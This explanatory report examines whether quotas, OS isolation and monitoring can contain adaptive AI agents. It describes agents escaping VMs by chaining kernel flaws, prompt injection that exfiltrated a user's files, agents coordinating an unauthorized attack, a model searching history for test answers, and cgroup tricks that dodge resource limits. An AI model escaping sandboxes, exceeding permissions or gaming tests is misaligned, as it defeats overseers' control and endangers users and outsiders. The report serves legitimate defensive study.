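# How far compute quotas and operating-system isolation can contain an adaptive software agent

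## What quotas and isolation do, and what an adaptive agent changes

Operating systems normally use quotas and isolation to keep one program from harming the rest of a computer. A quota is an enforced limit on a resource, such as processor time, memory or data sent over the network. Isolation prevents a program from reading, changing or contacting anything its operator hasn't assigned to it. Engineers developed both for machines that many people share, and cloud companies rely on them to run strangers' code side by side. A sandbox is any restricted environment for running untrusted code, whatever enforces the restriction.

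AI agents have become a large new source of such code. An agent is a language model connected to tools. The model writes a command, another program runs it, and the model reads the result before choosing its next step. This loop makes the agent adaptive, meaning that it can observe what blocked it and try something else. Whether quotas and isolation can contain it depends on where the limits and isolation boundaries are, which is easiest to see by following a single request from top to bottom.

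### One request through the layers

Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a script that analyses sales data. The agent decides to run a small program that reads a configuration file and then downloads a missing software package from a public site.

A model's command is only text unless a harness, the program that connects the model to its tools, acts on it. An operator can limit what the model can do at this stage by leaving out a tool. The operator can also keep the harness separate from the code it launches. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does this in its framework for testing models, where the harness sits outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, according to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*.

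Once the command runs, it becomes a process, which is a running program with its own memory. The processor checks each memory access, so the process cannot read other processes' memory. Quotas on memory and processor time apply at this level, and on Linux a kernel feature called control groups tracks usage.

An ordinary program cannot operate a disk itself. To read the file, the process must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. The kernel returns either the file's contents or an error. Several mechanisms can restrict access at this point. A system-call filter blocks whole classes of request, and a path rule confines the process to certain folders. A container gives a group of processes a private view of the system in which other files do not appear, but those processes still make their calls to the same kernel as everything else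 on the machine.

A virtual machine (VM) adds another layer underneath by simulating a computer with its own kernel. The system call goes to this guest kernel, which then reads from a disk that is also simulated in software. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a driver in the guest writes the request into shared memory and signals a program on the host, which processes the request and signals back. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart, confines the guest to its own memory and these simulated devices. Files that the operator never connects to the VM are absent from it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a desktop agent, Claude Cowork, whose VM receives only a settings folder and the folder the user has selected from the host. The user's folder can be read-only, writable,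 or writable without permission to delete.

The download takes the longest route, through the guest kernel and a simulated network device to the host, and from there to the internet. Traffic leaving a sandbox is called egress, and the usual way to restrict it is a proxy that checks each destination against a list. A proxy can also manage credentials. Abdollahi and colleagues build on OpenShell, Nvidia's runtime for agents, in which a small process beside the agent intercepts every attempt to open a connection and forwards it to a supervisor outside. The supervisor checks the policy, adds any password or key the remote service requires, opens the connection and relays the data, so the agent can use the key without holding it. The supervisor could also enforce a traffic quota. Once the agent installs the downloaded package, third-party code runs inside the sandbox with all the agent's rights.

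This route crosses two borders. In *SideKernel*, a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, Prasakis (2026) separates the border with the host from the border with the network. The host border protects the user's machine, while the network border keeps data from leaving the sandbox and protects outsiders from attack by the agent. Even a flawless VM has only the host border if its internet connection is open.

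### Secrecy, integrity and availability

Security engineers group possible harms into three kinds: loss of secrecy, when someone reads information without authorization; loss of integrity, when someone changes it without authorization; and loss of availability, when authorized users can no longer use the machine or its data.

Quotas mainly protect availability. A memory ceiling keeps a runaway program from starving other programs of memory, whether the cause is a bug or malice, but it does almost nothing to limit what the program reads. Even a traffic quota of one megabyte a day, tight enough to make most work impossible, would let out ten thousand access keys a day, since a key might be only a hundred characters long. Isolation mainly restricts what a program can access and does less to protect availability. The design of Abdollahi and colleagues offers guarantees about files, network requests,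 credentials and logs, but expressly excludes denial of service.

Of the three, secrecy is the hardest to protect with isolation, because a permitted channel can carry secrets as easily as other data. Anthropic reports a case in which a malicious file in a user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. All the isolation mechanisms worked as intended, and the proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to function, was on the list of approved destinations. Anthropic now treats each entry on such a list as allowing everything the destination can do.

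A sandbox's contents can also reveal information to the agent inside it. AISI closed all outside network access except the connection to language models, then told an agent to find out what it could about its surroundings. The agent identified the organisation and the operator's full name, and worked out part of the institute's cloud set-up.

### The reference monitor

The usual standard for judging isolation dates from 1972, when the US Air Force wanted to run secret and unclassified work on the same computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the idea of a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what is permitted.

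Anderson set three requirements for the security mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, because a program that can alter it can pass any check. It must always be invoked, and any program exempt from checking counts as part of the mechanism and must meet the same standard. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

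Anderson then applied these requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, which resembles a reference monitor. But to read or write files, the program had to call on the operating system, most of which ran with that check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the operating system itself counted as the checker, Anderson argued, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times. The three requirements appear almost word for word in the US government's current catalogue of security controls. However, according to CSF Tools' *AC-25*, the control containing them is in none of the catalogue's baselines, not even the one for high-impact systems.

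The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a boundary to hold. "Trusted" here means only that the boundary depends on it. Abdollahi and colleagues run the agent and its supervisor in separate, hardware-protected VMs. They list their trusted computing base as the hardware, the platform's firmware and the supervisor's entire VM, including its kernel, policy engines, simulated devices and logging service.

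The attack surface is the part of the trusted computing base that untrusted code can interact with. A flaw deep in the base does no harm until something untrusted can reach it. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson (1972) located the main points of attack in input and output handling and in the services an operating system offers to programs. The file read and the download passed through those places.

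### Three kinds of workload

How strong isolation must be depends on the program it contains. A buggy program causes damage at random. It may overrun its memory or fill a disk, but it does not search for the rare request that the kernel mishandles, and it does not exploit such a request if it makes one by chance. When Anderson wrote, operating-system controls existed to contain accidents and gave virtually no protection against a deliberate attempt. He warned against inferring that operating systems must be secure because they already have to protect themselves from buggy programs.

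A fixed malicious program, such as a computer worm, exploits a flaw using only the methods its author built into it. If the target runs a different version of the software, the attack may fail, and the program cannot develop a new one. Once defenders repair the flaw, every copy that relies on it stops working against their systems.

An adaptive agent does not have these limits. In the most detailed account of one at work, Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), an engineer at the security company told OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber to escape an ordinary VM and read a file on the host. The engineer counts three escapes, though the first froze the host. After each of the first two, the engineer updated the software and the agent moved on to other weaknesses. It started with a recently published flaw, then used flaws that developers had fixed but whose fixes had not reached the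 engineer's version of Linux. Its last escape combined four flaws, three of which had no fix at the time (zero-days). Over about twelve hours, the agent abandoned several failed approaches, read source code and research papers, built small test cases and, as instructed, kept a ledger of its findings.

The conditions favoured the agent. It started outside the VM with a login to it, and the engineer restarted the machine whenever an attempt froze it. In a data centre, a frozen host might well have ended the exercise. The exercise also used only one engineer's machine. However, the engineer did not supply any of the flaws.

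An adaptive agent resembles the malicious user in Anderson's study, a programmer with legitimate access who probed the system from inside and used the computer itself as a tool. People with that skill were rare and expensive, so most operators could assume that none were in their sandbox, and people often called the worry paranoid. With an agent, the workload itself has the skill, and an operator may be running a thousand copies of it.

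Slow patching was tolerable when few people could turn a published flaw into a working attack. The agent in the Trail of Bits test built an attack for a flaw that had no public one, and the engineer now considers any distribution without rapid updates vulnerable. Maintainers also grade flaws one at a time and put off fixing the minor ones, which works poorly when an agent can combine them. The last escape used four flaws, and the fix for one of them had not reached the engineer's distribution because nobody had recognised the flaw as a security problem.

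An agent whose notes outlast a run does not have to start over after a failed attempt, though operators also tend to assume it does, especially if they wipe the sandbox after every run. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined an incident in which OpenAI agents used a shared message board that nobody had authorized to coordinate a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

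An agent may try to get around its restrictions even if its author isn't hostile. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. In the company's experience, more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Outsiders can also give an agent hostile instructions. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude an ordinary-looking prompt that included an order to send access keys to an outside address, and Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs.

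Some designers have responded by ignoring the agent's motives. Prasakis treats the agent as an adversary with full privileges inside the sandbox, regardless of what made it hostile, and Abdollahi and colleagues assume that it already controls the kernel of its own VM. Anderson's three requirements still apply under these assumptions because none of them depends on the attacker being slow or ignorant.

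### What counts as holding

A claim that a sandbox holds means little unless it specifies what the sandbox protects, for how long, and against how much effort. The Trail of Bits engineer also tested the agent against Firecracker, a microVM (a virtual machine with very few simulated devices). The agent did not escape, but it froze the host by exploiting kernel flaws that developers had already fixed in the latest version. In that trial, the boundary protected the host's files but not its availability. The engineer adds that the agent might have escaped "given even more time".

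Whether containment has failed also depends on which boundary the claim is about. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) presents a benchmark in which an agent that can already run commands inside a container must escape it. Each container runs inside a VM, so an agent that succeeds has defeated the container but is still confined by the VM.

Effort is harder to state than time. It includes the model, the number of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), the number of copies at work, access to the isolation software's source code and the amount of human help. The work needed to guess a password is easy to calculate, but an agent that gets out of a VM usually does so by finding a software bug, and nobody can say in advance how long the search will take or whether there is a bug to find. A time quota cuts this search short, though it doesn't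 strengthen the isolation. Trail of Bits recommends limiting how long agents can operate and starting each use from a clean environment.

Testing can show that a boundary fails, but not that it is sound. Anderson made this point about the "tiger teams" that tried to break into computer systems at the time. Every known team had succeeded, but if one failed, the system's security would still be unknown. A stronger guarantee than a good test record requires an argument from the design, with its assumptions stated. Abdollahi and colleagues promise that, if everything in their trusted computing base works correctly, the agent's file and network requests stay subject to the policy and its actions stay in the log, even after it has taken over its own VM. Their guarantee does not cover information leaks through timing or the agent's misuse of a remote service it has permission to contact.

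## Three answers to whether containment can hold

Security specialists have drawn three conclusions from the agent escapes of 2026. Some think that practical boundaries fail once an agent is capable enough. Others think containment is an engineering problem that AI companies have handled badly and could handle much better. The companies mostly treat a boundary as a way to limit damage and slow an agent down, and rely on monitoring, quick human response and the agent's training for the rest of the protection. Few people hold any of these views without qualification.

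### Practical boundaries fail against a capable agent

Artem Dinaburg, the engineer who ran the Trail of Bits test, wrote that nobody can any longer "assume a mere VM will contain a sufficiently advanced AI agent". Dinaburg's argument is that, to be useful, an agent that builds and tests software needs a network connection and a way to move files in and out, and its operator usually wants to see its screen. Each of these requires software on the host that the agent can send data to. One of Dinaburg's VMs was breached through the library that gave it a network connection, and Dinaburg had not known what that library was. Owners can hardly patch or remove a component they don't know is there.

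Dinaburg recommends treating such agents as an "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for skilled, well-funded attackers who work on one target for as long as it takes. Bruce Schneier, a respected security technologist who lectures at Harvard, endorsed the conclusion in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), but he added only the words "It won't work" to a quotation from Dinaburg and gave no new evidence.

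Dinaburg's conclusion concerns off-the-shelf VMs, so it is narrower than the headline that VMs won't contain these agents. The agent did not escape Firecracker, and Dinaburg recommends that kind of stripped-down VM as a start, together with logging, active monitoring, time limits and least privilege (giving a program only the access its task requires). This advice would make little sense if no boundary could slow an agent down. In the test, a general-purpose VM run by a competent engineer with ordinary habits repeatedly failed to contain one agent. Extending that result to every boundary would require showing either that all practical boundaries contain a flaw the agent can find or that containment is impossible in principle.

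*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the judgement that researchers generally consider confinement impossible to maintain. The best-known attempt to prove this appeared in 2021.

### The proof that containment is undecidable

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that total containment is impossible because of a limit on what can be computed. The paper calls a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to humans, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a test, written Harm(R, D), that always finishes and correctly determines whether running program R on input D would harm humans.

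Their proof relies on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program T and input I, whether T will eventually stop or run forever. Alfonseca and colleagues construct a program called HaltHarm that runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then harms people if that run finishes. HaltHarm therefore causes harm exactly when T halts on I. Anyone with a perfect Harm test could apply it to HaltHarm to determine whether any given T halts on any given I. Turing proved that this is impossible, so a perfect Harm test cannot exist.

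To extend the argument to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues have to assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program on any input and could take at least one harmful action.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, replies that the theorem covers arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. It points out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. *On Controllability of AI*, which is otherwise sympathetic to the pessimists, notes the same restriction. The CSER response adds that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. That approach is poorly suited to a coding agent, whose job is to write and run new programs.

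A more serious weakness is the definition of "containable", which requires a strategy that blocks everything harmful and allows everything else. A sealed computer with no outside connection keeps people safe but fails this definition, because it blocks harmless output as well as harmful output. The theorem rules out a perfect filter, but Alfonseca and colleagues accept that an approximate one could work with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate".

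A time quota weakens the result further. No general method can decide whether a program ever halts, but anyone can find out whether it halts within a million steps by running it for that long. Agents are limited in the same way, because operators give them only hours to run. Predicting their behavior within that limit is impractical rather than impossible, since a full rehearsal takes as much computation as the real run and nobody can simulate the world that supplies an agent's inputs.

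### Blocking without predicting

Reference monitors, firewalls and most of the protections in operating systems and hardware watch a program's steps and stop it just before a forbidden one, without trying to predict what it will do. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell, asked what a mechanism that does only this can enforce. (He is not Bruce Schneier, who endorsed Dinaburg's conclusion.)

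One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read" and allows every step. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to "file read", and from then on it halts the program at any attempt to send. The monitor needs no information about the program's purpose or what the program would have done next.

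A monitor of this kind can handle HaltHarm without determining whether T halts. It lets T run and intervenes only if the program reaches the harmful action. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) shows that a check that must accept or reject every program before it runs, as the Harm test must, can enforce only decidable policies. A monitor, by contrast, can easily enforce a rule against ever writing to a disk's boot sector by comparing each attempted write with a list of protected locations.

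Schneider identified three conditions that a policy must meet before a monitor can enforce it. Let σ be one run of a program and p(σ) the statement that this run is acceptable.

- The policy judges each run separately. A program complies if p(σ) is true for every run σ that it could produce.
- A violation is permanent. If p(τ) is false for an opening stretch τ, it is false for every run that continues from τ.
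- A violation appears in finite time. If p(σ) is false, then p is already false for some finite opening stretch of σ.

Computer scientists call a policy with these features a safety property, which requires that some specified bad thing never happen. Hamlen and colleagues later found that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because no real monitor could enforce some of the policies that meet them.

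Access rules and limits on memory or tokens meet the conditions, because the monitor can refuse any request that would break them. A promise that nobody will wait more than ten seconds for a resource is harder to enforce. A monitor can easily recognise a violation, but it may be unable to prevent one, because it can stop programs but not the passage of time. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) accounts for this by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

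Information flow fails the first condition because a monitor cannot tell from watching a single run whether a program has leaked a secret. Suppose a program reads a secret number and prints a 7. It has leaked something if a different secret would have made it print an 8, but nothing if it would have printed 7 whatever the secret was. The run looks identical in both cases. Schneider notes that monitors which claim to prevent leaks actually enforce a stricter rule, one that rules out leaks along with much else. The ban on sending after reading is such a rule. It prevents leaks, but an agent bound by it could not use the company's records to answer a customer's email.

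A monitor can therefore avoid Alfonseca's theorem if the harm consists of recognisable actions and the monitor is sound. Schneider's conditions for soundness are close to Anderson's, but also require the monitor to be able to stop the program. Even the simple rule about sending depends on a complete list of the ways to send, some of which may lie deep in the system. Dinaburg's agent defeated its VM at this point, by corrupting the software that enforced the rules. The dispute is therefore about whether engineers can build and maintain a monitor that meets the conditions, which is not a question of computability theory.

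### Containment as an engineering problem

The optimists argue that a vulnerability is a mistake in particular code, and that any one version of a program contains a limited number of mistakes. The models that find these mistakes for attackers can also find them for defenders. In *Everything is about to "go dark"* (2026), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, warned that AI may make software so secure that police and intelligence agencies lose much of their ability to break into it. Defenders face a backlog that feels huge, often decades' worth of bugs, but Green thinks they are making progress.

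Engineers can also remove code. The devices in Dinaburg's VM were simulated by a program called QEMU. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, QEMU maintainer Paolo Bonzini said that one feature the agent exploited was "only needed for Windows XP/2003 and honestly it should be retired". An operator running a coding agent does not need to support a twenty-year-old version of Windows, and without the feature the flaw would have been harmless.

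For the code that remains, some researchers aim for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. CSER counts the verification of an operating system among the field's successes, and the best-known example is seL4, a small kernel with a machine-checked proof. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, told Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) that security researchers should work harder on sandbox mechanisms, and that Mickens's own group had published designs for software and hardware that make escapes more difficult. But Mickens doesn't think this is enough, saying in the same interview that even the leading companies cannot guarantee how their models will behave, and calling for regulation.

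The Trail of Bits test partly supports this side, because Firecracker, which has far fewer features than QEMU, was the harder target. But the agent found new flaws in QEMU even after Dinaburg had rebuilt it from the newest source, and a limited number of mistakes can still be very large. Developers also keep adding code, and with it new mistakes. The flaws will run out only if developers fix them faster than they add new ones and the fixes reach the machines that need them.

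A simpler argument is that most of the failures came from poor sandbox design, not from the limits of the technology. The blogger Martin Alderson examined the published reports on the 2026 incidents and found network restrictions so loose that "every infosec person I know would have failed that sandbox design in review". Alderson's explanation is that people who train models are used to defences that work most of the time, whereas security engineers expect the fix for a known hole to work every time. They would treat a database patch that stopped 99.99% of attacks as another vulnerability. Alderson thinks the obvious lesson is to test hacking ability only on computers with no internet connection. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced such a rule when Alderson wrote.

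Green (2026) assessed the debate in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* and sided with the security specialists on this point. Green found no sign that OpenAI had a security team with clear authority over its training and evaluation runs, and concluded that outsiders can't yet tell whether the problem is the models or bad infrastructure. This conclusion gives the optimists limited support, because the failure of badly built boundaries is little evidence for or against well-built ones.

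### Boundaries that limit damage and buy time

Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do. It argues that better training and safeguards have reduced the chance, while the possible damage grows with every new ability and permission. A boundary is meant to cap that damage. Anthropic would build the boundary first and shape the model's behaviour second, because a trained model only tends to behave well, while a VM cannot leak a password it does not contain. In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for the available caps and did not ship it.

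Users of Anthropic's coding agent approved about 93% of the actions for which it asked permission, and paid less attention as the number of requests increased. An automatic reviewer now handles many of these decisions, but it misses about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task. Anthropic found that the standard hypervisors and system-call filters held, while the parts it had written itself failed. This supports the optimists' faith in mature tools, but none of the failures Anthropic analyses in detail involved an agent spending hours attacking the hypervisor.

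OpenAI came to a similar position after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In its August postmortem, as quoted by Green, the company promises clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run, and promises to train models to distrust unauthorized instructions. Green also quotes an anonymous engineer on OpenAI's agent security team, who explains why a sandbox is not enough. A model in training may need hundreds of tools, downloaded packages, other computers and the internet. The company has to isolate the model while preserving that access, monitor it in thousands of environments at once, and be able to stop a run that goes wrong.

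Green accepts this reasoning and compares such a sandbox to a prison with impregnable walls and an open front gate through which visitors and packages pass. The walls still help because they force all traffic through the gate, but safety depends on inspecting that traffic. Agents produce far too much of it for people to read, so another model must inspect it, probably a cheaper and less capable one. Green therefore considers a guarded sandbox "just another version of the alignment problem", because the inspecting model must itself be trusted.

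This objection is strongest when the guard must judge an agent's intentions. Much of the work at the gate is simpler, such as checking whether a request carries the right credential, which a fixed rule can do. Meta's personal agent Muse, which Green describes with some admiration, uses models outside the sandbox to assess whether an action is safe but leaves the decision to a deterministic program. Green still expects a worm to get through eventually, because obedient agents can pass harmful instructions to one another by email or in shared documents without leaving their sandboxes. To stop this, a fixed rule would have to tell harmful messages from useful ones, which is again the problem of information flow.

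One defence can also interfere with another. When companies asked why their intrusion-detection software could not see Claude Cowork's activity, Anthropic explained that the VM containing Claude also blocked the software from seeing inside. Administrators can now retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Three layers that each fail 10% of the time

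The case for combining defences is that the probabilities of independent failures multiply. Suppose an agent has to get past three layers, such as a container, a VM and a network proxy, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. If every failure comes from one weak component that the layers share, all three fail together 10% of the time, so the two extra layers add nothing. This is the worst case, because three layers cannot fail together more often than any one of them fails.

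Real systems lie between these extremes. Suppose the shared component fails with probability s, each layer's own parts fail with probability p, and these failures are independent. Each layer still fails 10% of the time overall if 1 − (1 − s)(1 − p) = 0.1, and all three layers fail together with probability s + (1 − s)p³.

| Chance that the shared component fails | Chance that all three layers fail |
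|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% |

In the second row, only a tenth of each layer's failures have a common cause, yet the combined risk is more than ten times what it would be if the layers failed independently. A fourth layer with the same weakness would lower the risk only from 1.07% to 1.01%. Once layers share a component, strengthening that component is more useful than adding another layer.

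QEMU and Firecracker, the two programs in the Trail of Bits test, both depend on the host's Linux kernel, and the agent froze the machine through kernel flaws under each of them. Models can share weaknesses too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used GPT-5.6 Sol to help review transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. Green points to METR's remark that Sol "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. A reviewer that adopts the agent's perspective is not an independent layer of containment, though Green advises treating such evidence with some scepticism.

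The multiplication also assumes a single attempt. Suppose an agent has an independent 10% chance of beating each layer every time it tries. If it must start over after each failure, it needs 1,000 attempts on average to get through all three layers. If it can keep its position after beating a layer, it needs an average of ten attempts per layer, or thirty in total. Dinaburg's advice to begin each use with a clean environment stops the agent from keeping its position between uses.

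However, a software flaw is usually either present or absent, and a reliable attack on it will work again on the same version, even in a clean environment. For these flaws, the 10% is better read as the chance that a layer contains a flaw the agent can find with the time and money it has. More effort then raises that chance for every layer at once. Anthropic reports a comparable effect in attacks that hide instructions in the material a model reads. Against Claude Opus 4.7, such attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt.

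### Where the answers part

How much the three camps disagree in practice depends on the particular system, starting with whether its operator can enforce quotas. If the operator can hold an agent to a few hours and a fixed number of tokens, a boundary only has to last that long, and the case for buying time becomes much stronger. Dinaburg's agent first froze the host after about an hour, using a flaw that was already public. A limit of a few hours might have cut short its later search for new flaws, but not its use of the known one. The boundary also has to last longer than the quota implies if the agent can obtain uncounted resources or pass its notes to a successor.

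The optimists and pessimists also disagree about whether engineers can make the trusted code sound. The optimists need a kernel and hypervisor that are small enough to prove correct, or at least to clear of findable flaws, but can still run the software that agents use. If such a system exists only for specialised devices, Dinaburg's pessimism will still be fair for the systems most people run.

Even a proof that a program is correct normally assumes that the hardware behaves as specified, but processors can leak information between programs that the software keeps apart. Dinaburg's agent tried to exploit hardware flaws to read the host's memory on a machine whose owner had switched off the usual protections, but found the results too unreliable to use. Whether such leaks matter depends on what an attacker could learn at a realistic speed and whether the machine holds secrets worth the effort.

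Operators have to keep the boundary intact after building it. The OpenAI engineer whom Green quotes describes thousands of researchers constantly adding tools and changing software in their environments, where any change can undermine an assumption the security team made earlier. A proof of the hypervisor would not cover a new entry on the list of permitted websites. Alderson quotes a report of 31 August 2026 in which Anthropic wrote that it was setting its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, and infers that good outbound controls had not been in place before.

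Monitoring helps only if somebody acts on it in time. On 27 June 2026, about two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity. Staff correctly traced it to an evaluation, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. Alderson says that the control worked perfectly, but the run continued.

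## How Linux control groups limit resources, and where the accounting has failed

The usual way to limit a sandbox's processor or memory use on Linux is a control group (cgroup), a kernel feature that counts and restricts what a group of processes uses. Google engineers developed the first version in 2006 and 2007, and it entered the standard kernel in January 2008, according to *An introduction to control groups (cgroups) v1* (Kerrisk, 2019). Container software such as Docker uses cgroups to set its limits. These limits work only if the kernel counts usage correctly, and researchers have found several kinds of work that it counts toward the wrong group or does not count at all.

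### Groups, weights and maxima

Control groups form a tree. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's official description of the current version, explains that every process belongs to exactly one group and that a new process starts in its creator's group. An agent therefore cannot escape a limit by launching more programs. A group's limit also covers all of its subgroups. If an operator allows a container 4 gigabytes of memory, software inside may divide that amount among subgroups, but no subgroup's setting can raise the total.

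Each kind of resource has its own controller, the part of the kernel that measures and restricts its use. The kernel enables no controllers by default, and maximums default to unlimited, so a process can belong to a control group without any limit on its resource use.

An operator can restrict a group with a weight or a hard maximum. A weight sets the group's share when groups compete. If two groups with weights of 100 and 200 are both busy on one processor core, the first gets a third of the time and the second gets two-thirds. If the second goes idle, the first can use the whole core. A weight therefore protects other programs from a busy one but doesn't cap what the busy one can use. A hard maximum applies even when the rest of the machine is idle.

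The maximum for processor time consists of a quota and a period. With a quota of 50 milliseconds and a period of 100 milliseconds, a group can run for 50 milliseconds in every 100, which equals half a core. Once it uses up the quota, the group cannot run again until the next period starts, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *CFS Bandwidth Control*. The kernel adds up the time from all cores, so a program that runs on two cores at once uses up this quota after 25 milliseconds and waits for the other 75. The kernel hands out the quota to each core in small slices, 5 milliseconds by default, because constantly updating one central account would slow down a large machine.

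The other main controllers react differently when a group reaches its maximum:

| Resource | What the maximum limits | What happens at the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Running time per period | The group's processes pause until the next period |
| Memory | Amount held at one time | The kernel tries to free some of the group's memory, and kills processes in the group if it can't |
| Disk input and output | Bytes or operations per second on each device | The kernel delays further requests |
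| Processes | Number existing at one time | Attempts to start another process fail |

Memory also has a softer limit, above which the kernel slows the group down and reclaims memory without killing anything. Heo recommends it as the main control, provided another program watches the group and decides whether to grant more memory or end the job. Process IDs need their own controller because a program that endlessly copies itself can use them all up before it reaches its memory limit.

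None of these limits caps total use over time. A group limited to half a core can use half a year of processor time in a year, so an operator who wants to cap a job's total use needs a separate limit.

Control groups also don't hide any part of the system, so containers rely on other kernel features for their private view of it. The controllers run inside the kernel they help protect, so they are only as tamper-proof, in Anderson's terms, as the kernel is. An agent that takes over the kernel can change its own limits.

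### Time that nobody measured

An agent may be able to exceed its quota without taking over any part of the system. An early demonstration involved a hypervisor, which divides processor time among virtual machines (VMs) much as the kernel divides it among control groups. In *Scheduler Vulnerabilities and Attacks in Cloud Computing*, Zhou, Goel and colleagues (2011) studied Xen, the hypervisor on which Amazon had built its cloud service. Xen estimated each VM's processor time by checking every 10 milliseconds which VM was running and attributing the whole interval to it. The estimate was fair for ordinary programs, whose activity is unrelated to the timing of the checks, but a program written to defeat it could run with almost none of its processor time counted.

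In the laboratory, six VMs shared two cores, so each VM's fair share was one-third of a core. The hostile VM obtained about 85% of a core in the main test and up to 98% under the best conditions. With a hard cap of 33%, it still got about 80%. On Amazon's servers, it reached 85% despite a cap of about 40%. Amazon's changes to Xen protected the other VMs, so the extra time came from idle capacity and Amazon bore the loss.

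Zhou and colleagues fixed this flaw with four alternative schedulers, one that timed each VM exactly and three that checked at random moments. Random checks work because, over a long enough period, the number that occur while a VM is running is proportional to the time it runs. All four schedulers held the hostile VM to about a third of a core, with an overhead of less than 1% of processor time. Amazon also released a patch.

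### Work charged to somebody else

Exact timing doesn't help if the kernel charges the time to the wrong group. When a program makes a request, the kernel often passes part of the work to its own background threads or to a service on the host, and charges that part to their groups instead of the program's. The kernel's threads belong to the root group, which has no limits. The kernel also does some work while handling interrupts, the signals that demand its immediate attention, and may not charge that work to any group.

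In *Houdini's Escape*, Gao, Gu and colleagues (2019) tested how much work a container could cause without having it counted against its limits. They ran Docker containers without special privileges, and under several limits at once, on a 12-core desktop and a dedicated 36-core Amazon server. In the most severe of five cases, events in the container made the kernel repeatedly start a helper program on the host. A container using 7.4% of one core kept all 12 cores of the desktop busy. Under a tighter cap, the host did about 200 times as much work as the kernel charged to the container. Limiting the container to 50 processes reduced the multiple on the Amazon server only to 144.

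A processor benchmark in a neighbouring container ran about 95% slower on the desktop and 84% slower on the Amazon server. Assigning the two containers to different cores hardly helped, because the helper programs could run on any core.

The usage statistics were also wrong, which could mislead anyone using them to find the container responsible. Docker reported about 16 megabytes of memory for the hostile container while the host's memory use rose by about a gigabyte. In another case, which involved writing cached data to disk, a neighbour's sequential writes on the desktop fell to 2% of their normal speed, but the statistics showed no disk activity by the container responsible. In a third case, a logging service on the host built up such a backlog that it kept slowing the machine after the container had stopped its work.

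Gao and colleagues found no single fix for these problems. With some effort, the kernel could place a new helper process in the control group of the container that triggered it. A background thread that serves every container is harder to account for, because the kernel would have to track and charge each piece of work separately, which slows the system down. Sometimes it isn't clear which container to charge. If one container forces the system to write out another's data, charging either for all of it seems unfair. Gao and colleagues suggest limiting how often a container can request such operations.

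### Resources that nobody counts

Containers also share many of the kernel's internal tables and counters, which Yang, Shen and colleagues (2021) call "abstract resources" in *Demons in the Shared Kernel*. For example, Linux limits the total number of open files on a machine. If one container uses up that limit, the others cannot open a file or start a program, even if they have plenty of memory and processor time left. The paper found that of the 13 controllers in the first version of control groups, only the process-count controller covered an abstract resource.

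To find out how many others there were, Yang and colleagues wrote a program that searched the Linux source code for shared resources that a container could affect. After manual checking, 1,010 remained. They then tested whether a container could keep consuming each one, and succeeded with 501. Some of the rest belonged to drivers for hardware that they didn't have. Running out of some of the 501 might do little harm, so they chose seven whose effects they understood and tried to exhaust them on the four largest cloud services.

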